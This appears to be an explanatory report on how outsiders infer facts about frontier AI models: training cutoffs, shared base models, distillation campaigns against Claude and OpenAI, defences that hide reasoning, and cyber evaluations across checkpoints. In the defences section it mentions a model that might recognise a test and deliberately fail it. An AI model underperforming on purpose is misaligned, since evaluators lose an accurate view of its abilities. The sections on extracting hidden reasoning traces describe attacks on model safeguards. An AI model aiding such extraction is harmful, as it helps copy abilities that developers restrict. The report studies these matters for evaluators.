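The evaluator's head start would have ended when Anthropic announced the change, but an outsider can recover information from the vocabulary itself for as long as the company offers the model.

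OpenAI publishes its tokenizers with their merge order, so they don't need to be reconstructed. The software company Playcode found in *real price of frontier models* that token counts from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exactly matched a tokenizer that OpenAI had published more than two years earlier. An evaluator could tell from a single reply if an unreleased OpenAI model stopped matching it. Google's approach is closer to Anthropic's. Outsiders can get token counts for Gemini but not its vocabulary, according to *The African Language Tax* (2026). But Google does publish the tokenizer for its open Gemma models, which Hayase and colleagues think is probably a shortened version of Gemini's. If so, their estimate that 28% of Gemma's data is in languages other than English would apply to Gemini too.

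## Inferring training cutoffs and shared base models

Outsiders test a model on recent events to estimate when its training data ends. The same test can provide clues about whether two releases share a base model, the model produced by the first and largest stage of training.

### Reading a date from answers

Testers can estimate a model's training cutoff by asking it about many events of known date, plotting its accuracy by month and looking for a sharp drop. On one such quiz, with answers scored from 0 to 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.18 for events in September 2023, 0.97 for October, 0.07 for November and 0 for December. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the model's cutoff.

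The quiz comes from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the University of Lodz, collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, then checked every question by hand and kept 1,713. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death in January 2024, rather than predictable ones such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

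Each model has to answer briefly or write "I don't know". DeepSeek V3, another language model, then compares each answer with the correct one and scores it 0, 1 or 2. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

The team locates the drop with a standard change-point program, which divides the scores into stretches and measures how far each score lies from the average of its stretch. The program adds a penalty for each division so that it doesn't split the scores at every small fluctuation.

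GPT-4o's monthly averages for July to December 2023 were 1.29, 1.32, 1.18, 0.97, 0.07 and 0. Treated as one stretch, they average 0.81, and their squared distances from that average total 1.86. Splitting them after October gives two stretches that average 1.19 and 0.04, and reduces the total to 0.08. With a penalty of 0.5 per split, this split would be worthwhile, but a second would not, because it could reduce the total by at most another 0.08. The real program uses individual answers instead of monthly averages, and it can find several drops without the number being set in advance.

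Like Li's quiz on obscure facts, this quiz needs only text responses and would cost a dollar or two. Its questions cover events only through October 2025, so dating a newer model requires new questions, which anyone can write from the news.

Right answers about recent events are much stronger evidence of a model's training cutoff than wrong ones. A model that cannot search the web but knows who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024 has almost certainly seen text written after the shooting. If it doesn't know, it may have seen too little about the shooting, or its developer may have trained it to decline such questions. Pęzik and colleagues therefore treat the date when accuracy drops as the earliest probable end of the training data.

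### Declared and detected cutoffs

Pęzik and colleagues also publish an online table of monthly scores for 44 models. For many of them, it lists the developer's declared cutoff and the cutoff date the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Detected drops | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | June 2024 | 2021 or 2023 |
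| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June and October 2024 | Not listed |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 | Not listed |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

The last drop is within two months of the developer's declared cutoff for the first five models, but seven months early for Claude Opus 4.5. That model's declared cutoff is August 2025, yet it averaged 1.5 for events in December 2024 and only 0.21 for March 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a training set that ends in August contains relatively little about the preceding spring.

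The drop in recall for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, comes ten months early. The model's recall was low even before the drop, averaging 0.72, and it averaged 0.19 afterward. Smaller models remember fewer facts from any date, which also makes their cutoffs harder to locate. Google declared an August 2024 cutoff for both the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the drop came in May 2024 for the larger version and January 2024 for the smaller one.

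Many models show more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, while its refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer text.

The online table gives a reason to doubt this. Eighteen of the 44 models have a drop in February 2023, and they come from at least ten companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral. So many developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may get harder in March 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no detected drop at that point, but it scored 1.46 for February, 0.68 for March and 1.36 for May. A partial cutoff is more convincing if models with later cutoffs do well on the same questions.

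### Reported and effective cutoffs

Even an accurate cutoff date can mislead, because a model may know one subject up to 2023 and another only up to 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a particular source, which is the date of the version of that source that the model matches best.

One study collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured open models' perplexity on each version. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually follow. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff.

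For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia on other sites. The programs developers use to remove duplicates also miss copies that differ by a few edits, which means the many old versions of a page can outweigh the newest one.

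van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a more accurate signal in grammar. They gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The estimate is the first year for which the past forms are less likely than the others. If a model gave the past forms 60% for 2022 and 40% for 2023, and most of the rest went to the other forms, the estimate would be 2023.

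Across 13 base models, this estimate differed from the true cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. The perplexity method was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months, and for one model it produced a cutoff of January 2029, five years too late.

These two methods need more access than the event quiz, which is the practical choice for an outsider who sees only text. Measuring perplexity requires the probability of every token in a text that the outsider supplies, but the interfaces that NightVision relies on report probabilities only for tokens the model writes. The verb-tense test requires the probabilities of just five words. These hold over 90% of the total on average, so an outsider who sees only text could in principle estimate them by sampling the next word many times. However, a commercial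 assistant would probably reply to "In 1960 there" with a question instead of continuing the text as a base model does.

### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

The simplest approach is to ask a model for its cutoff, but the answers in the table above are often wrong by a year or more. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models learn the answer to a closely related question, what year it is, late in training.

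Before fine-tuning, two versions of the open model OLMo2 named years between 2011 and 2016 on average, with less than 7% confidence, although their training data ran to 2023. After fine-tuning on example conversations in which 2023 was the most common year, both answered 2023 every time. A developer who reused conversations written for an older model could therefore train a new model to give an outdated answer.

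The year a model states is also easy to change. When the system prompt named a different year, the models repeated it in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted dates also mostly failed to change the year their tenses implied. A developer who wanted to hide a cutoff could easily alter what the model tells people, but it would be much harder to alter how the model uses tenses.

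### The dispute over OpenAI's base models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 during 2025, without announcing which of them had a new base model. Competitors would like to know, because a new base model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a long gap between new base models could mean that a company was struggling to improve pretraining.

In January 2026, Daniel Paleka, a co-author of the 2024 paper that recovered the widths of OpenAI's models, posted a plot of several models' recall by date in an online discussion. A second plot, which also covered GPT-5.5, appeared after that model's release in April. It used people's deaths, which have exact dates and occur all the time. The *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*, a collection of links on the writer Gwern's website, credits the second plot to a user named bhalstead, who credited Paleka with the idea.

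In these plots, the curves for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have similar shapes. Recall dips for events in late 2023, where GPT-4o's knowledge ends, then recovers for the first half of 2024 and then declines. GPT-5.2's curve has no such dip. Its recall for 2022 and 2023 is lower than that of the other models, and its accuracy drops sharply from the middle of 2024, a year before its declared cutoff.

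Participants inferred that OpenAI had trained one base model for GPT-4o and later trained it further on newer text, a step called mid-training, to make the next three models. The dip would then be the boundary between the two datasets. The first dataset would have contained little about events from the last weeks before its collection ended, and the second may have contained little about them too. On this view, GPT-5.2 has no such boundary because it came from a new base model.

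The LLMLagBench scores offer some independent support. GPT-5 averaged 1.85 for January to August 2023, 1.34 for December, and 1.86 for May 2024. The December questions were not unusually hard, since Grok-4 scored 1.69 on them and Gemini 3 Pro 1.76. But each month has only about 30 questions, so the dip amounts to about seven wrong answers, and the change-point program did not flag it.

One objection was that the quiz counted refusals as errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about half of GPT-5.1's, but that could simply be because OpenAI had trained it to say "I don't know" more often. A participant posted a plot of how often each model guessed and argued that the change was too small to explain the drop. Refusals also explain the curve's shape less well than its height. If a model declined more questions of every date, its whole curve would be lower, but a dip in late 2023 would still be visible.

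A more serious problem is that recall shows what data a model learned from, not which weights its training started from. OpenAI could have trained a new base on the old data and the same additions, and the curve would look much the same. Further training can also move a cutoff without a new base. OLMo2 had two stages of training, the second on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Between the two stages, the year implied by its verb tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

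Thin coverage of recent events also makes the end of a curve hard to interpret. One participant took the plot to mean that GPT-5.5's data stopped at the end of 2024, which was about a year too early. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) that it crawled the web until about December 2025 and used some data from as late as February 2026.

Other arguments in the dispute concerned cost, design and size rather than recall. One participant calculated that if GPT-5 cost $250 million a month to run, a base model that was 40% cheaper to run would save $100 million a month, which could quickly cover the cost of training it. The participant had little confidence in these figures. Others replied that a new base also means repeating months of careful tuning. Some thought GPT-4o and GPT-5 must have different bases because GPT-4o was built to handle sound and images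 directly and, in their view, GPT-5 was not. Others suspected that GPT-4.1 was smaller than GPT-4o, which would make a shared base unlikely.

OpenAI has since answered part of the question in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (30 July 2026), which describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Leaks had led many people to believe that GPT-5.5 was the company's first new flagship base since GPT-4o, so the recall plots were a better guide to GPT-5.2 than the rumours. However, OpenAI does not define "prior model". If the term covers only released models, GPT-5.2 could still have started from an unreleased base that it shares with other models.

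It is still unclear whether GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model. Their similar curves make this plausible. The case that GPT-4o also shares that base is weaker, since it rests mainly on the dip in late 2023. One participant wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share a base, but did not link to a source.

### How long a cutoff stays secret

By inferring an unreleased model's cutoff, an evaluator can learn roughly when the developer stopped collecting data. If the cutoff is later than the previous model's, the developer has either trained a new base model or extended an old one, and other clues can help distinguish the two. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7. An early tester of Opus 4.7 could have found both five months of newer knowledge and the new tokenizer, which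 together are stronger evidence of a new base than either is alone.

A shared cutoff is much weaker evidence that models share a base. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and all three use the same vocabulary. They could have the same base, but Anthropic could also have trained several bases on the same data.

A model's training cutoff and base model usually stay secret only until release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on sale in the European Union. It puts the end of the web crawl at about May 2026 and the newest data at no later than 6 August, four weeks before release. OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra, like GPT-5.2, is not a modification of a prior model, a question that had been argued over for months in the case of GPT-5.2. The equivalent summaries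 came more than seven months after release for GPT-5.2 and more than three months after release for GPT-5.5.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL, an Irish research group, found 80 such summaries but criticised many as vague or incomplete. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission tells developers who extend a model with newer data to update the summary if the new data changes it significantly, and to publish the update with the modified model.

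From the day a model is released, any customer can plot how accurately it answers questions about events from each month. People used this evidence in the dispute over base models, but the summaries do not include it.

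## Copying a model's abilities from its outputs

The methods described so far infer a hidden fact about a model, such as its width or training cutoff. In distillation, a developer collects a model's replies and trains another model to write similar ones, without needing to know how the first model works or how large it is.

### From replies to a trained student

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also uses these terms. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing faulty code. It sends 10,000 broken programs to the teacher and saves the replies. It then filters the replies, for instance by running each repaired program and discarding those that still fail. The company trains the student on the remaining replies, say 7,000, by adjusting the student's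 weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token of the teacher's reply.

The student mainly learns the skills that the prompts call for. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but cannot steal an entire model.

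Distillation is common and usually legitimate. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The disputes are about companies that use another company's model to build a rival product, which the leading US developers' terms of service forbid.

### Training on text and on full probabilities

Training a student model on the teacher model's full probabilities gives it more information than training it on text alone, because the data then includes the probability of every possible token at each step, not just the token the teacher produced.

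Suppose the teacher is the model from the earlier softmax example, which gave its three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The student currently gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Each training step moves the student's logits in proportion to the gap between a target and the student's probabilities. The target is the teacher's 67%, 24% and 9% if the student trains on full probabilities. If it trains only on the teacher's text, the target is 100% for the token the teacher wrote and 0% for the others.

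| What the student sees | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | +17 | −6 | −11 |
| Text in which the teacher wrote token 1 | +50 | −30 | −20 |
| Text in which the teacher wrote token 2 | −50 | +70 | −20 |
| Text in which the teacher wrote token 3 | −50 | −30 | +80 |

If the teacher chose each token in proportion to its probability, the three text corrections would average out to the first row. But a text contains only one sampled token at each position, so a student needs many more examples to learn the same thing from text.

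Google researchers developed the full-probability method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A company distilling its own model can use this method easily because the company can read every logit. Outsiders usually have to work with text, since Anthropic's interface returns no log-probabilities and OpenAI and Google have removed them from many models. Toner says that distillation today often just means prompting one model to write training data for another.

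### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which gives a student model little to imitate. The reasoning trace contains the intermediate steps, the failed attempts and the checks. It is also much longer. In the sample reply from OpenAI's guide, the visible text was 14% of what the model wrote.

According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), OpenAI tested how much the exact wording of reasoning traces matters by training student models on coding and defensive security work, giving some of them exact traces and others high-level summaries. Both groups had fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The students given exact traces did better.

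### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
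| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but it did more than collect answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which supplies the reward a student model needs for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. These reconstructions may differ from the original reasoning traces, but they still provide step-by-step training material. Moonshot later tried to recover Claude's reasoning too.

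Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence", citing shared infrastructure, reports from other firms, and account data that matched staff members' public profiles. It did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also had a policy interest, since it already supported US controls on chip exports and argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

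The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much any student improved. Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that public information did not show how much it had helped them. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they kept pace with US companies, citing their own research and other ways of acquiring secrets, such as hacking and recruiting insiders.

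### Claims by OpenAI, Google and the US government

People suspected DeepSeek before Anthropic's post. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo on 12 February 2026 accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google had also reported distillation attempts by the time Toner testified.

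Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times the total for all three companies in February. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories, according to the title of The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

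That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They concluded that the companies had extracted billions of tokens and that distillation was the core of their development strategy, which goes well beyond Toner's assessment. The agencies based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, neither of which measures what the student models learned.

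Some details in the advisory are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released publicly.

At the end of September, OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign began in early July and targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

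Governments were already involved before OpenAI described the campaign. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that US officials had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies by late July, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could also address the problem. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

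### How many examples are enough

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a smaller model did much better at mathematics when trained on R1's outputs than when trained directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained six open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems in all. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

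In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their student, also a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 examples. They collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, then selected examples that were well written, difficult and varied.

| Training examples | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
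| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

Choosing the examples well mattered more here than having 59 times as many, although a difference of one problem could easily be chance.

The student probably learned little mathematics from 1,000 solved problems. The s1 team suggested that it had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the examples mostly brought out that ability. The clearest evidence that the result depends on what the student already knows comes from *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained two generations of Qwen model of the same size on the same 800 or so examples. The newer one scored about 60% on the AIME and the older one about 10%.

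Larger training sets do improve the student somewhat. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15 points more than a same-size student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Part of the gain came from better data, which the team built after running more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and teachers. In those experiments, the best teacher was not the model with the highest scores.

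The gains from extra examples also depend on the difficulty of the problems. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), Sun, Zhou and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 examples were enough for a student to solve AIME problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase would add about the same gain, until accuracy levelled off at about 65%. The student still could not solve the very hardest problems.

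### Five thousand evaluation transcripts

An evaluator who runs an unreleased model ten times on each of 500 cybersecurity tasks produces 5,000 transcripts. Anthropic attributed 30 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek. The campaign it attributed to Alibaba generated 5,000 exchanges in less than three minutes at its peak.

Counting transcripts can understate the value of an evaluation record when the model works as an agent, because one transcript can then contain many exchanges. If the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next 50 times per task, the evaluator ends up with 250,000 exchanges, more than in DeepSeek's campaign.

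The record would still cover only 500 different problems, but the ten runs of each are useful, since Guha and colleagues found that collecting up to 16 answers per question improved their student models. If the model succeeded in 60% of runs, a developer would have 3,000 successful transcripts to train on. The 2,000 failures would also be useful, because comparing a failed run with a successful one on the same task can teach a student which choices mattered.

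With full reasoning traces, this set is larger than those used for s1 and LIMO. A capable student model could probably learn from it to plan a long security task, use the tools, check the results and recover from mistakes. It would gain most where it already had the underlying knowledge. It would also do better on the 500 tasks themselves, which would make them useless for testing it.

The set could not give the student general ability, because cybersecurity transcripts contain little about medicine, law or writing in Polish. The transcripts would also teach the student few facts, and they don't reveal the teacher's weights, its training data or the methods its developer used.

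The format of the record matters as much as its size. If the tasks were four-option multiple-choice questions and the evaluator saved only the answer letters, the record would hold at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes, which is too little to copy a model's abilities from.

After release, a rival can collect most of these outputs as a customer, and MiniMax turned to a new model within a day of its release. The lasting exposure comes from raw reasoning traces and from replies written with the safeguards off. Evaluators need those replies to measure how much a model could help an attacker, but they would be the most dangerous part of a leaked set, because a student model trained on them could learn to do work that the released teacher refuses. OpenAI's experiment with exact traces suggests that such training works in security.

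The transcripts can help copy a model's abilities only if they reach someone who trains models, through theft, a leak or a breach of contract. The risk therefore also depends on how long evaluators may keep the transcripts.

### Defences and their cost to evaluators

The main defence against copying is to hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic sends users Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which users send back with each later message so that the model can continue its work. If an evaluator with ordinary access saved 5,000 transcripts and they leaked, they would expose the model's actions and answers but not its reasoning, which only Anthropic can read.

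Replacing the raw reasoning trace with a summary also deprives the evaluator of evidence. O'Shei argues that reasoning, though not completely reliable, is often the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong. If a model fails a dangerous task, the raw trace might show whether it lacked the skill or recognised the test and chose to fail. A summary could leave out the one sentence that distinguishes the two.

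Anthropic tightened its rules further in 2026. According to its help page *Preserved thinking*, if users of its newest models change the earlier messages, tools or system prompt in a conversation, the request fails unless they let the service drop the reasoning that came after the changed part. The rule applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for four other models.

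This can affect a test in ways that are easy to miss. Evaluation software often shortens the history of a long task or adds a reminder halfway through. If it then drops the earlier reasoning to avoid an error, the model may do worse than it would for a customer whose software follows the rule. On several models, an account also can't reuse reasoning from an unlinked account, so a second institute that tried to resume a saved run would start without the earlier reasoning.

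Anthropic and OpenAI both report large improvements. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new measures cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, expresses the same claim as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences that range from model training to account enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can cover only the campaigns Anthropic has detected and the attacks OpenAI thought to try.

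The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers, to make them less useful as training data. This is the most harmful defence for evaluators, because they might not know it was happening. If it lowered a model's success rate from 60% to 50%, an evaluator would record 500 fewer successes in 5,000 runs and report that the model was less capable than it is.

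A test could easily trigger such a defence. Anthropic lists the signs of distillation as very high volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and content valuable for training. A test that runs 500 security tasks ten times each matches all three, though on a much smaller scale. Toner warned that measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too.

Developers can avoid this by exempting evaluators' accounts, but the transcripts from those accounts are then fully usable for distillation. Toner describes an arrangement that would reduce the conflict, in which auditors work inside the company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement, read the raw traces there, and leave with only their findings. However, other researchers could not check those findings against the full record.

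## Reading progress from successive versions of a model

Testing an unreleased model once shows roughly what it can do. Testing several versions can also show how fast the developer is improving it, which abilities are growing, and how near it is to release. The versions can be checkpoints (copies saved at different points in one model's training) or separate models that a company releases one after another.

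Early access gives an evaluator an advantage over customers only if the change between versions is larger than chance would produce and outsiders could not have predicted it.

### How many tasks it takes to see a change

Suppose an evaluator gives 100 tasks to two checkpoints saved two months apart, and they solve 40 and 55. Luck accounts for part of each score, because another 100 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. For scores p and q on n tasks each, the standard error of the difference is

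√{[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n}

The standard error here is √[(0.24 + 0.2475) / 100], or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1 to 29 points. The model has probably improved, but the rate could be anywhere from under 1 point a month to about 14.

Using the same tasks for both checkpoints reduces the standard error. If the newer one solved 20 tasks that the older one failed, and failed 5 that the older one solved, the standard error would fall to about 5 points. Detecting whether progress is speeding up is much harder, because it takes at least three versions. If a third checkpoint solved 70 tasks, the two gains would be equal, but the standard error of the difference between them would be 12 points. The true gain could have shrunk or grown by 20 points without the evaluator noticing.

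Real tests are often smaller. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of 21, so it could easily be due to chance. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

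Counting completed steps gives more information per attempt than counting completed attacks. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The Mythos checkpoints also show that an early test can give a misleading picture of the finished product. AISI received the newer checkpoint after it had reported on its pre-release test, and The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic's partners got it too. Epoch AI, an AI research group, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a "much stronger" version that Anthropic gave to participants in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme.

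### The o3 that ARC Prize tested and the one OpenAI sold

On 20 December 2024, the non-profit ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's o3, which came out four months later. Its ARC-AGI test consists of puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. OpenAI chose two settings, in which the model made either 6 or 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these figures for 100 private puzzles:

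| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The token counts in both columns work out to about 56,000 per attempt, so the model used the extra computing to make more attempts rather than longer ones.

The costs are less certain, because OpenAI had not yet set a price and ARC Prize had to multiply the token counts by an assumed one. The first estimates used a price that works out to about $60 per million tokens, which put the 1,024-attempt setting at around $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* then gave a figure of possibly $30,000 per puzzle. The current estimate uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. All three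 estimates use the same token counts and differ only in the assumed price.

ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the 1,024-attempt runs but said that they used about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper runs. Willison (2024) noticed that this ratio allows a rough estimate, since the cheaper runs on 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677, and 172 times that is about $1.15 million. The estimate was probably about double the actual cost, because by ARC Prize's token counts the 1,024-attempt runs used only 86 times as many tokens on those puzzles.

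The released o3 did much worse, scoring 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. The unanswered puzzles also tended to be harder, so 82% probably overstates what the model could do.

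OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model, tuned for chat and with less computing available for each answer. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on them. The December result therefore showed what OpenAI could achieve if it spent heavily, but was a poor forecast of what customers would get.

A year after the first test, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize called this a roughly 390-fold gain in efficiency, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted in *GPT-5.2*. The figure depends on the assumed price of o3, and would have been about 2,900 at the March 2025 price. It also depends on which o3 run is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little under half as much as the 6-attempt run at $26 and scored 15 points higher.

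The saving came from generating fewer tokens. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, so $11.64 paid for at most 69,000 output tokens, while o3 used 57 million tokens per puzzle in its 1,024-attempt runs. A competitor could have worked this out from published scores and prices.

### Three OpenAI models on one network

By late 2026 AISI needed a harder test than The Last Ones. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

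| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

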